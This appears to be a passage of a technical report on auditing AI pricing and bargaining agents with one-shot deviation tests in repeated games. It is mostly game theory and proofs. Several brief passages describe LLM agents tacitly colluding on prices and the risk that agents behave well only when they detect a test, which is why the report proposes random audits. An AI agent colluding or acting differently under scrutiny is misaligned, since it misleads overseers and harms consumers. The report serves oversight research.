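# One-shot deviation tests for AI agents in repeated games

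## Repeated games, histories and the auditor's two questions

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game every round, and each choice can depend on what happened earlier. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, calls this economists' basic model of long-run relationships. Its central theme is that players can use information about past play to reward or punish one another, which allows outcomes that would not be possible if they played only once.

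Software agents have begun to play games of this kind. Tran and Yu (2026) note in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that agents built on large language models are starting to set prices, bid, negotiate and trade for firms. An auditor wants to know whether such an agent's good conduct would last. That often depends on what the agent and its partners would do after events that rarely or never happen, such as a sudden betrayal by a partner that has always cooperated. A one-shot deviation test examines these cases one at a time. For a given record of past play, the auditor compares what the agent would earn by following its strategy with what it would earn by changing a single action and then returning to the strategy.

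### One game, many histories

The game played in each round is called the stage game. Here it is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell gives agent 1's payoff, then agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, an agent gets more by defecting whatever the other agent does. It gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* applies the same payoffs to two construction firms bidding for city contracts, where a high bid is cooperation and an undercutting bid is defection. The city would prefer that the firms undercut each other. Whether cooperation counts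 as good conduct therefore depends on who commissions the audit, so this report uses the neutral term "intended strategy" for the strategy the designer or auditor wants the agent to follow.

A history is the record of all actions taken before the current round. A strategy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. Under the textbook chapter's definition, a plan is invalid if it leaves out even one history, including one that the plan itself would never bring about. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma can end in four ways, so ten rounds can produce 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, different histories. If both agents follow strategies without any randomness, exactly one of these will occur. Histories that arise when everyone follows their strategy are on path, and all others are off path.

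To compare long streams of payoffs, game theorists use a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's. It has a second reading as the chance that play continues for another round, in which case the game lasts 1/(1−δ) rounds on average, or ten rounds when δ is 0.9. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2018), in *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games*, find this second reading especially convenient for artificial agents, since a machine may fail at any moment. For payoffs u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, the discounted average payoff is

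(1−δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

Manea (2016) points out in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring* that the factor 1−δ puts the result on the scale of one round. With it, endless mutual cooperation is worth 3 for any δ. Without it, the discounted sum would be 30 at δ = 0.9 and 300 at δ = 0.99. An agent that gets 5 once and 1 in every later round has a discounted average of 5(1−δ) + δ = 5 − 4δ. An agent's continuation value is the payoff it can expect from the next round on if everybody follows their strategies.

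### What a record of cooperation leaves open

Suppose two agents have cooperated for a thousand rounds. Agent 2 may be following a rule of always cooperating, even after a defection. It may also be following grim trigger, which cooperates until the other side defects and then defects forever, or tit for tat, which copies the other side's last move. The thousand rounds look the same in each case. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) pairs tit for tat with grim trigger and gets mutual cooperation in every round, although the two rules respond very differently to a partner that defects once and then cooperates again.

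The difference greatly affects what agent 1 gets from defecting. If it switches to permanent defection against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 5 per round. Against grim trigger, the same switch earns a discounted average of 5 − 4δ per round, which is 2 at δ = 0.75. Continuing to cooperate earns 3 per round in both cases. A record of a thousand rounds of mutual cooperation is compatible with either partner, so an auditor can't tell from it whether agent 1 would gain or lose by defecting.

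*Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* describes experiments in which subjects built models of strategies from records of prisoner's dilemma play. They were good at recognising unconditional, punishing and counting strategies when the histories allowed it. When several strategies fitted the data equally well, they tended to infer a punishing one. An auditor who reads a steady log as evidence of mutual deterrence may be making the same unsupported inference.

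The worry also applies to trained agents. Tran and Yu trained copies of a small language model to set prices, one version against a rival that copied its last price and another against a rival that cheated by undercutting. In the main runs they report, each version, paired with its own copy, earned profits about 96 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the experimenters forced one agent to cut its price, a copy of the first version did not respond at all, while a copy of the second matched the cut in full. Profits and prices alone would not have distinguished the two pairs. Training against a cheater does not reliably produce agents that enforce the high price, however, since only four of the nine such runs did so by this test.

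Like the auditor, the players may be unable to learn from on-path play what the others would do off path. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Levine and Fudenberg (1993) study players who each do the best they can given their beliefs about the others, where those beliefs are correct about everything that happens on path. The players' beliefs about off-path behaviour may be wrong, and play that stays on path never contradicts them. For example, two unconditional cooperators at δ = 0.75 might each be run by an owner who believes that the other agent follows grim trigger. Given that belief, cooperating is sensible because it yields 3, while defecting would yield 2. Each owner could in fact collect 5 per round by defecting, but neither will learn this without a defection.

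### Equilibrium, and threats nobody would carry out

A best response is a strategy that no other strategy beats, given what the others do. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium when they are best responses to one another from the start of the game. Write σ for the full set of strategies, σᵢ for that of player i, σ₋ᵢ for those of everyone else, and Uᵢ for the discounted average payoff of player i. The condition is then

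Uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy σ′ᵢ.

The two deceived owners above fail this condition, since permanent defection would raise the payoff of either one from 3 to 5.

Nash equilibrium compares whole strategies from the first round only. A threat of punishment can therefore deter the other player from deviating even if the punisher would not want to carry it out, and an audit that checks only for Nash equilibrium can miss this. Burkov and Chaib-draa illustrate the problem with a modified prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection is far worse for player 2 than for player 1.

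| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, −2 |

Suppose both players follow grim trigger, with δ = 0.9. If player 1 defects, it gets 3 once and then 0 forever, for a discounted average of 0.3, compared with 2 from cooperating. Player 2 has even less reason to defect. The two strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium in which the players cooperate in every round.

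Now suppose that player 1 has defected anyway. Under grim trigger, both players defect from then on, and player 2 gets −2 in every round. Player 2 would get −1 by cooperating while player 1 defects, so carrying out the threat leaves it worse off. The threat deters player 1 only as long as player 1 believes it. A player 1 that realized player 2 would do better by cooperating could defect and expect 3 per round from then on.

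The economist Reinhard Selten closed the gap in 1965 with a stricter condition. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that are best responses to one another after every history, including those off path. The name refers to subgames, since the remainder of the game after a given history is a subgame. Selten settled on the name in 1975 in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, where he wrote that the condition's purpose was to rule out strategies that prescribe disequilibrium behaviour in subgames that play never reaches. He won a Nobel Prize for the work in 1994. According to Academia Europaea's *Reinhard Selten*, it drastically reduced the number of Nash equilibria by excluding threats that are not credible.

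Under certain conditions, the one-shot deviation principle lets an auditor check only single changes of action instead of comparing every alternative strategy after every history. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) states the principle for its own setting.

Agents in a subgame-perfect equilibrium do not necessarily behave well. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents that defect in every round, whatever has happened before, are in subgame-perfect equilibrium, because neither reacts to the other and so each can only lose by cooperating. Burkov and Chaib-draa use the same reasoning more generally to show that a subgame-perfect equilibrium always exists, since players can repeat an equilibrium of the stage game after every history.

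### Conformance and incentive

At any history h, an auditor can ask two separate questions about an agent. The conformance question is whether the agent does what the intended strategy prescribes after h. The incentive question is whether a different action at h would give the agent a higher payoff, given how everyone would play afterwards.

The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other. If the intended strategy is unconditional cooperation and both agents follow it exactly, either agent could still gain 2 in any round by defecting, without reducing its later payoffs. The reverse is true of the two permanent defectors when the auditor wants cooperation. Neither agent can gain from another action at any history, but both violate the intended strategy in every round.

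The two questions also call for different material. An auditor can work out the incentives of an intended strategy on paper, before anyone has built an agent. The auditor might find that grim trigger is a subgame-perfect equilibrium at δ = 0.75, and a developer might then train an agent that cooperates with its partner but never learns the punishment, because no partner defected during training. The finding about grim trigger is still correct, but it does not describe the agent. Permanent defection was supposed to give the partner a payoff of 2 and now gives 5, so one agent's failure to conform has also created an incentive problem for the other.

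When the intended strategy prescribes probabilities, an auditor has to test conformance statistically. If it prescribes cooperation with probability 0.9 after h, a single defection proves nothing. Ten cooperative choices in a row have a probability of about 0.35 if the agent conforms and about 0.11 if it cooperates only 80 percent of the time, so even ten observations at the same history provide only weak evidence. In *Test-then-Punish* (2026), the players do this kind of inference themselves. They commit in advance to a cooperative pattern of randomised play, test each other's actions against it, and switch to punishment when the test detects a deviation. One of the proposed tests limits the risk of punishing a player who has not deviated over an infinite horizon and still detects deviations in finite time. An auditor could use the same method, though off-path histories seldom recur often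 enough in ordinary play to provide enough data.

Many deployed agents are frozen policies, meaning that the developer has switched off learning and exploration and the agent applies the same rule however much more another rule would earn. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, a paper on price-setting programs, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) remark that algorithms are "neither tempted nor deterred", but hold that one can still properly ask whether a frozen policy is a best response to its partner. That question has a definite answer regardless of what happens inside the program.

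The answer matters because a frozen policy has an owner, who can retrain the agent, replace it, or override it for a round. An override can fairly be described as a one-shot deviation, since somebody changes one price by hand and then returns control to the program. If the incentive test shows a gain, the agent's good conduct lasts only until the owner notices the gain and thinks it worth the trouble. An override costs almost nothing, but retraining can be expensive. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point to earlier experiments in which pricing agents, moved to a new partner with learning left on, needed tens of thousands of further rounds to coordinate again. A firm retraining at live prices would lose profit during those rounds, so a small gain from a new policy may not persuade it to change. Because the owner decides whether to intervene, the incentive test should use the owner's payoffs and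 discount factor, which can differ from those the developer used in training.

### Reading, querying, or logs alone

How well an auditor can answer either question depends on access to the agent. Both are easiest to answer when the auditor can read the agent's strategy. The pricing agents of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso choose among 15 prices and remember only the last price of each side, so a complete strategy is a table with 15 × 15 = 225 entries. An auditor can check every entry and settle conformance for every situation that the agent can distinguish. To answer the incentive question, the auditor also needs the partner's table, because the value of a deviation depends on how the partner would react. With both tables, the auditor can calculate that value exactly.

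A language model offers no such table. Even someone who has all of its numerical weights must run the model to learn what it does after a given history, so its strategy can only be queried. Tran and Yu query their agents by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to deviate for one round, and comparing what follows with the undisturbed original. This forced deviation gives the auditor an off-path observation on demand, but only for one history at a time. Some of their agents see the last 30 rounds of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, a window of that length could hold 4³⁰ different records, more than a billion billion, so an auditor with query access works from a sample and has to choose it well.

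Asking an agent what it would do is a poor substitute for putting it in the situation. Tran and Yu report that most of their agents that wrote about price wars never waged one. An agent might also behave differently when it recognises a test, so *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits to keep agents from learning to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. The tools it lists for auditors include replaying past episodes under changed conditions, using diagnostic prompts, and searching a model's internal states for shared plans. Such searches might one day let auditors read some of what they can now learn only by querying the agent.

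An outside auditor, such as a competition authority, often has only logs. A single recorded action that the intended strategy forbids is enough to refute conformance, at least when that strategy involves no randomness. Logs can support conformance only for histories that occurred. They provide almost no evidence about incentive, because the profit from an action nobody took depends on reactions nobody recorded. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that market data of this kind cannot by themselves identify the mechanism behind a high price. Accidental deviations help a little. If a software fault makes one agent defect in round 400, round 401 shows part of the other agent's plan, but only for that one history.

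## Why checking one step at a time can be enough

Subgame perfection requires comparing an agent's strategy with every alternative strategy after every history, and there are far too many alternatives to try. In ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a strategy must specify an action at 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁹ = 349,525 histories. A strategy without randomness picks one of two actions at each history, so there are 2 to the power of 349,525 such strategies, a number with more than 105,000 digits. One-shot deviations require only 349,525 tests per agent, because there is only one alternative action at each history. The one-shot deviation principle gives the conditions under which passing all these tests is enough to establish subgame perfection.

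### The principle

Write Vᵢ(h) for player i's discounted average payoff from the round that follows history h onward, if everybody follows the strategies σ. Suppose that player i takes action a in that round and then returns to its strategy. Its payoff from h onward becomes

(1−δ) × (expected payoff of a in this round) + δ × (expected continuation value after a).

The gain from the one-shot deviation is this amount minus Vᵢ(h). A strategy passes the test at h if no action gives a positive gain. If the strategy randomizes at h, the auditor still needs to try only single actions, because a mixture of actions never gains more than its best action.

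The one-shot deviation principle applies to repeated games in which the players observe all past actions, and either payoffs are bounded and discounted with δ below 1 or the number of rounds is finite. In these games, the strategies σ are a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if no player can gain by a one-shot deviation at any history.

If no alternative strategy raises an agent's payoff after any history, then no one-shot deviation does either, because a one-shot deviation is itself an alternative strategy. *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining* (Manea, 2016) proves the more useful converse, that ruling out profitable one-shot deviations after every history rules out all profitable alternatives, for a wider class of games that also includes bargaining by alternating offers. The proof allows infinitely many actions in a round, as when a pricing agent can name any price on a continuous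 scale. Players must observe past actions so that each knows which history has occurred, and agents that see or remember less need a version of the test that includes their beliefs.

Each test changes one agent's action and holds everyone else's strategy fixed, so passing every test doesn't show whether agents could gain by changing course together. Two agents that always defect pass every test with a payoff of 1 each, although both would get 3 if they switched to cooperation at the same time.

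### From Blackwell to repeated games

Once the other players' strategies are fixed, the remaining player faces an ordinary decision problem. Mathematicians first stated the principle for such problems. Ray's *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle* credits it to the statistician David Blackwell, whose paper "Discounted Dynamic Programming" appeared in 1965. Dynamic programming is the mathematics of sequential decisions, where each choice affects the situation in which the next is made. Blackwell's earlier paper, *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, described the basic model, in which a decision maker observes the state of a system, say once a day, and chooses an action. The action brings an immediate income and moves the system to a new state with known probabilities. Income n days ahead is multiplied by βⁿ, where β is below 1. In a repeated game, the history of play takes the place of the state.

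Game theorists reached the same result by studying games with a last move. In 1953 Harold Kuhn gave an algorithm that starts at the end of a finite game and works backwards, checking at each decision whether the player could do better while all later decisions stay as they are. In a finite game, this check cannot miss a case where a player would gain by changing two moves together but not by changing either alone. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015) raise this possibility in *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?* and describe the one-shot deviation principle as precisely the claim that finite games rule it out.

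An infinite game has no last stage to work backwards from. He and Sun (2020) summarise how researchers extended equilibrium theory to such games. Zermelo studied games with alternating moves in 1913. In 1965, Selten proved that subgame-perfect equilibria exist in games that allow simultaneous moves, provided the numbers of players, actions and stages are finite. Fudenberg and Levine covered infinite-horizon games in 1983. The condition they used, continuity at infinity, is also the usual condition for the one-shot deviation principle in infinite games.

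### Undoing the last change

Suppose a plan earns an agent more than its strategy does from some history h onward, and departs from that strategy only during the next T rounds. The plan may depart at several histories in the same round, for instance if the partner randomises and the plan reacts to the outcome.

After the last round in which the plan departs from the strategy, the plan follows the strategy. So from any history at the start of that round, the two differ in at most one action, and any such difference is a one-shot deviation. If that deviation raises the agent's payoff from there on, the strategy fails the test at that history, and no further search is needed.

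Suppose an agent can gain from a plan that departs from its strategy in finitely many rounds, and let h be the history at which the last departure occurs. If that departure raises the agent's payoff from h onward, it is a profitable one-shot deviation. If it does not, the agent can restore the original action at h without losing anything. The revised plan is still profitable and has fewer departures, so the same test applies to its new last departure. If none of the later departures raises the payoff, only the earliest remains. The plan still earns more than the strategy, so that departure is a profitable one-shot deviation. A profitable plan with finitely many changes therefore implies that some one-shot deviation is profitable at some history.

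The argument assumes that comparisons made partway through the game agree with comparisons made from the start. Ray calls this assumption consistency. The proof needs it in this form: if two courses of play coincide up to some point, and one is at least as good as the other from that point on, then it is also at least as good from the beginning. So when putting an action back in round 7 does not lower the agent's payoff from round 7 on, the agent can conclude that it does not lower its payoff from the start either. Discounted sums have this property because two courses of play that coincide for seven rounds have the same payoffs in those rounds, and the rest of each enters the total with the same positive weight, δ⁷.

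The one-shot deviation principle can fail even in a game with two decisions if the agent's preferences are not consistent over time. Suppose an agent can either stop and receive 1, or continue and then choose between a and b. At the start, the agent values continuing to a at 0 and continuing to b at 2, but if it reaches the second decision, it prefers a. The strategy "stop, and choose a if the second decision comes" passes the one-step test at both decisions, because changing only the first action would yield 0 instead of 1, and the agent would not want to switch from a to b at the second. Yet at the start the agent would rather change both actions and get 2. Discount rates that shift as time passes can produce this kind of reversal.

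Ray's note states consistency in the opposite direction, requiring that a path at least as good as another overall also be at least as good from the fork on. This excludes the reversal just described but leaves a small gap for ties. If the agent were indifferent between a and b on reaching the second decision, the example would satisfy Ray's condition, and the strategy would pass both tests without being optimal. This cannot happen with discounted payoffs, because they are consistent in both directions.

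### Cutting an infinite plan

In an infinite game a plan can depart from the strategy forever, as permanent defection does, and then there is no last change to undo. The proof deals with this by cutting the plan off. Let the agent follow the profitable plan for T rounds and return to its strategy afterwards. The cut changes payoffs only from the (T+1)th round on, and the weights of all those rounds in the discounted average add up to

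(1−δ)(δᵀ + δᵀ⁺¹ + δᵀ⁺² + …) = δᵀ.

Cutting the plan short therefore lowers its payoff by at most δᵀ times the payoff range, the difference between the highest and lowest payoff in one round. If this is less than the plan's supposed gain, the shortened plan is still profitable.

In this report's prisoner's dilemma, payoffs run from 0 to 5, a range of 5. Let δ be 0.9 and suppose that some infinite plan gains 0.1. Cutting the plan off after 37 rounds could lose up to 5 × 0.9³⁷ ≈ 0.101, slightly more than the gain. Cutting it off after 38 rounds could lose up to 5 × 0.9³⁸ ≈ 0.091, so at least 0.008 of the gain is left. The infinite plan therefore implies a profitable plan that lasts 38 rounds, and undoing that plan's changes from the last round backwards leads to a profitable one-shot deviation. Manea cuts a little later, when at least half of the gain is left, which would take 44 rounds here,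 but any positive remainder is enough for the proof. The cut has to come later when agents are more patient, and at δ = 0.99 the same gain of 0.1 requires 390 rounds.

Continuity at infinity is the general condition that makes such a cut possible. A game has this property if, for every player i,

lim (t→∞) sup |uᵢ(h) − uᵢ(h̃)| = 0,

where h and h̃ are complete courses of play, uᵢ gives player i's total payoff from each, and the supremum (roughly, the largest value) runs over all pairs that agree through round t. In words, once two courses of play have agreed for long enough, whatever happens later can make only a small difference to anyone's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the largest difference after t rounds of agreement is exactly 5δᵗ, which occurs when an agent gets 5 in every later round of one course and 0 in every later round of the other. Dall'Ara, in *Repeated Games with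 Observable Actions*, gives the two conditions that suffice in repeated games: each player's payoff is a discounted sum, and one bound limits the payoffs of all rounds.

The argument needs continuity only to cut a deviation down to a finite number of changes. Undoing those changes one by one works in any game, so games with a fixed last round don't need continuity. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger show that, in games where players move one at a time, checking single steps is enough if a player's last decision can always be identified, however many actions are available. When there is no last decision, another condition is needed. Ray's *An Infinite Extensive Form* (2006) describes a one-person game in which choosing *a* infinitely often gives a payoff of 1 and everything else gives 0. Always choosing *b* passes every one-shot test in this game, because no finite number of changes raises the payoff.

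Ray's note on the principle uses a slightly different continuity assumption. It allows the number of rounds after which later events hardly matter to vary from one course of play to another, whereas continuity at infinity requires a single number for all of them. If each round offers finitely many actions, the two conditions are equivalent. Both are stronger than the proof requires. Cutting a plan short must not lower the agent's payoff much, but the proof still works if doing so raises the payoff a lot. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger therefore prove the principle from a one-sided condition, lower semi-continuity, and report that Blair had done the same for single decision makers in 1984. *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game* (2023) also describes continuity at infinity as stronger than necessary.

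Computer scientists who study games on graphs have separate names for what each half of the proof establishes. *On the existence of weak subgame perfect equilibria* (2016) calls strategies a very weak subgame-perfect equilibrium if no one-shot deviation is profitable in any subgame, and a weak one if no deviation with finitely many changes is profitable. The proof gets from the very weak kind to the weak kind by undoing the last change, and from there to full subgame perfection by making the cut. *Weak Subgame Perfect Equilibria and their Application to Quantitative Reachability* (2015) notes that all three notions are equivalent in games with discounted sums.

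### Every history, including those that never occur

The principle requires a test at every history, both on and off the path of play. Testing only the histories that arise in normal operation, which are the ones an auditor can observe, is not enough. A strategy can pass all of those tests by a wide margin and still not be a best response even from the first round.

Suppose two agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9 and follow this rule. Both cooperate until one of them defects alone. From then on, the offender must cooperate in every round while the other defects. If the offender defects again instead, it defects forever after and the other always cooperates. Both agents ignore any other departure from the rule.

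On path, both agents cooperate and get 3 per round. An agent that defects once and then returns to the rule gets 5 in that round and 0 in all later rounds, while it makes amends. Its discounted average is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is 2.5 less than it would get by cooperating. The calculation is the same after any number of cooperative rounds. An auditor who tests only on path would conclude that cooperation is very secure.

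An agent that defects twice in a row does much better. It gets 5, then 1, then 5 forever, which gives

0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 4.64.

This is more than 3, so the two strategies are not even a Nash equilibrium. The on-path test missed the plan because the second defection happens at a history that the first one created. When the auditor calculated the payoff from a single defection, it assumed that the offender would then make amends as the rule prescribes, but making amends is a bad choice at that point. A test at the off-path history finds the fault, because following the rule there is worth 0, while defecting once more is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6.

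Forcing an agent to deviate from settled play has the same limitation when an auditor uses it to measure incentives. The experiment measures how much the agent loses from a single deviation if it then returns to its trained behaviour, but not how much an owner could earn by continuing to intervene.

The three conditions can be ordered from strongest to weakest. Strategies that pass the test at every history form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is also a Nash equilibrium. Strategies in a Nash equilibrium pass the test at every on-path history, because a profitable change at a history that occurs would raise the payoff from the start. Neither implication can be reversed. The rule about making amends passes the test on path but is not a Nash equilibrium. Grim trigger in Burkov and Chaib-draa's modified prisoner's dilemma is a Nash equilibrium but fails the test off path, where player 2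 gains by not carrying out its threat. Dall'Ara constructs a similar case with only two rounds.

An auditor who only needs to check for Nash equilibrium can skip some histories. When one agent deviates and its partner follows the strategy, play reaches only the histories that the deviating agent's own actions can bring about. The argument that undoes the last change uses tests only at these histories. If the partner does not randomise, an agent can bring about only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of the 1,048,576 possible ten-round histories. The rest occur only if the partner deviates too. They matter if both agents can malfunction, or if the auditor wants to know whether good conduct would resume after a period of disorder.

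An infinite game has infinitely many histories, so an auditor cannot test each one separately. Many strategies make this unnecessary because they sort histories into a few classes. The rule about making amends has five: cooperation, amends by agent 1, amends by agent 2, surrender to agent 1, and surrender to agent 2. The current class alone determines how every agent plays from then on, so one test per agent and action in each class covers all histories in that class.

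### When one-shot deviations gain a little

Auditors often have to estimate gains by simulation, and an estimate can't establish that a gain is exactly zero. Fortunately the principle has an approximate version. Suppose that no one-shot deviation gains more than g at any history. In the procedure of undoing changes, putting back the actions of the first round now costs at most g. Putting back those of the second round costs at most g judged from that round, and so at most δg judged from the start. For the third round the limit is δ²g. The total gain of any plan is therefore at most

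g + δg + δ²g + … = g/(1−δ).

The same limit applies to infinite plans, because cutting one off late enough reduces its gain by an arbitrarily small amount. Over T rounds without discounting, each round can contribute as much as g, so a plan can gain at most Tg in total.

The bound g/(1−δ) cannot be made smaller, because two unconditional cooperators reach it. Defecting never lowers either agent's later payoffs. At δ = 0.9, a single defection adds 2 to one round's payoff, which raises the discounted average by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Permanent defection raises the average from 3 to 5, a gain of 2, which equals 0.2/(1−0.9). The bound assumes that both gains are measured on the same scale. If the auditor measures the one-shot gain in plain payoffs, as 2, and the plan's gain as a discounted average, the factor 1−δ cancels and the limit is 2.

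Game theorists call strategies an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by switching to another strategy. *Local Distributed Algorithms for Selfish Agents* (2016) extends this to a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium, in which the same holds in every subgame. If no one-shot deviation gains more than g in any subgame, the strategies are thus a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium with ε = g/(1−δ). In *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games*, a reprint of their 1983 paper, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) show that the subgame-perfect equilibria of an infinite game are limits of subgame-perfect ε-equilibria of the same game cut off after a finite number of rounds, as that number grows and ε shrinks.

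The bound implies that an audit needs more demanding tests when the agent is more patient. If one-shot deviations can gain up to 0.01 in discounted average payoff, a longer plan may gain up to 0.1 at δ = 0.9 and up to 1 at δ = 0.99, which is half the difference between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Conversely, if a plan gains 0.1 at δ = 0.9, some one-shot deviation must gain at least 0.01, and the auditor's estimates have to be precise enough to detect a gain of that size.

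### The same result in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward, and its theory contains a formula from which both the principle and the approximate version follow. The field calls a strategy a policy, written π, and the discount factor γ. The advantage of an action is what the agent gains by taking it once and following π afterwards, so it is the gain from a one-shot deviation under another name. The performance difference lemma gives the total gain from replacing π with any other policy π′:

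V(π′) − V(π) = E[A₀ + γA₁ + γ²A₂ + …].

Here V is the value of a policy from a given starting state, and Aₜ is the advantage, measured against the old policy π, of the action the new policy π′ takes in round t. The expectation is taken over the states that occur when the agent follows π′.

Each advantage is the current reward, plus γ times the old policy's value in the next state, minus its value in the current state. The proof multiplies successive advantages by 1, γ, γ² and so on, then adds them up. The old policy's value in every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves the discounted sum of the new policy's rewards minus the old policy's value at the start. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) carries out this calculation assuming bounded rewards and γ below 1.

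*Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) cites a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first to state the lemma, and proves a version for a finite number of rounds. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) gives a version for games, in which one player deviates while the others keep to their policies. Its proof follows the deviation for T rounds and shows that the remaining rounds contribute at most γᵀ when total payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The proof of the one-shot deviation principle cuts off the later rounds in the same way.

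If no action has a positive advantage in any state, every term in the sum is zero or negative, so no policy can beat π. This is the one-shot deviation principle. If the actions of the new policy π′ have advantages of zero or more in every state, the sum cannot be negative, so π′ is at least as good as π. In reinforcement learning, this is called the policy improvement theorem. If no advantage exceeds g, the sum cannot exceed g/(1−γ).

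The policy improvement theorem also lets an owner act on all the failed tests at once. If the partners' strategies stay fixed, the owner can switch the agent to an action with a positive gain at every failing history without making it do worse from any history, even though each change was tested separately. *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) uses the same lemma to analyse a new training method, including a result on monotonic improvement, meaning that successive updates do not make the policy worse.

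For the rule about making amends, the lemma reproduces the earlier figures. The first defection has an advantage of −2.5. The second has an advantage of 4.6 but comes one round later, so it counts as 0.9 × 4.6 = 4.14. The agent then follows the rule, so the remaining advantages are zero. The sum is 1.64, which is the difference between 4.64 and 3.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) splits the lemma into two parts. The first averages the new policy's advantages over the states that the old policy visits. The second comes from the change in which states the agent visits, and an on-path test leaves it out. In the example, the first part is −2.5 and the second is +4.14, so the total is positive. An auditor who looks only at on-path histories would measure only the first part and wrongly conclude that the total is negative.

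Designers of learning algorithms also often work with the on-path part, because their data come from the old policy, but they keep the remainder small by changing the policy only slightly at each update. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) proves a limit on the error of 4γεα²/(1−γ)², where ε is the largest absolute advantage and α measures how far the old and new policies' action probabilities differ in the state where they differ most. At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.01, the limit is 0.036ε. An owner who deliberately overrides an agent replaces one action with another for certain, so α is 1 and the limit at the same γ is 360ε, which is too loose for an auditor to infer anything about untested histories.

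## Four strategies checked in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Grim trigger, tit for tat, win-stay lose-shift and a two-round punishment all keep a pair of agents cooperating as long as neither defects. They differ in how they respond to a defection, and only two pass every one-shot deviation test. Each strategy divides histories into two to four classes, so a complete check takes two to four tests per agent. The payoffs are again 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When only one agent defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

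### From histories to states

Game theorists describe strategies of this kind as finite-state machines, or automata. The textbook *Modeling strategic behavior* (2023) builds a single machine for all the players from four parts: a set of states, an initial state, a rule that gives every player's action in each state, and a rule that gives the next state from the current one and the actions the players actually took.

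Grim trigger needs a machine with two states. In the cooperation state, both agents cooperate. Any defection moves the machine to the punishment state, where both defect forever. Of the 1,048,576 possible ten-round histories, only the one in which both agents cooperate every round leaves the machine in the cooperation state.

Two histories belong to the same state if the agents would behave identically after both, whatever happened next. Burkov and Chaib-draa give an example for tit for tat. Two rounds of mutual cooperation lead to the same later play as a history in which player 1 defects, player 2 retaliates, and then both cooperate for one round, because tit for tat depends only on the last round.

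No finite machine can represent a strategy that cooperates only in prime-numbered rounds, because it would need infinitely many states. Artificial agents have finite memory, but Burkov and Chaib-draa cite a 1988 theorem by Kalai and Stanford that makes the restriction to finite machines fairly harmless. For any subgame-perfect equilibrium and any margin ε, some finite machine yields payoffs within ε of the original payoffs and is a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium.

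An auditor who infers states from an agent's behaviour can still group histories wrongly. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, used the same payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. When they extended the question to the last two rounds, Claude Sonnet 4 defected after a round of mutual cooperation if the other agent had exploited it one round earlier. A machine with one state for all histories ending in mutual cooperation would therefore misdescribe that model. The strategy inferred for Llama 3.3 was a Nash equilibrium when the researchers allowed for one round of memory, but not when they allowed for two.

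### The procedure

Once the machine is written down, the check has three steps.

1. List every state that some history can reach. This includes states that arise only after a deviation, or after several.
2. Find what each state is worth to each player if everybody follows the rule from there on. Write f(w) for the actions prescribed in state w and τ(w, a) for the state that follows when the players take actions a. The values then solve one linear equation per state: Vᵢ(w) = (1−δ)uᵢ(f(w)) + δVᵢ(τ(w, f(w))).
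3. In each state, replace one player's action by each alternative in turn. The deviation pays (1−δ) times that round's payoff plus δ times the value of the state it leads to. If this exceeds Vᵢ(w), the state fails.

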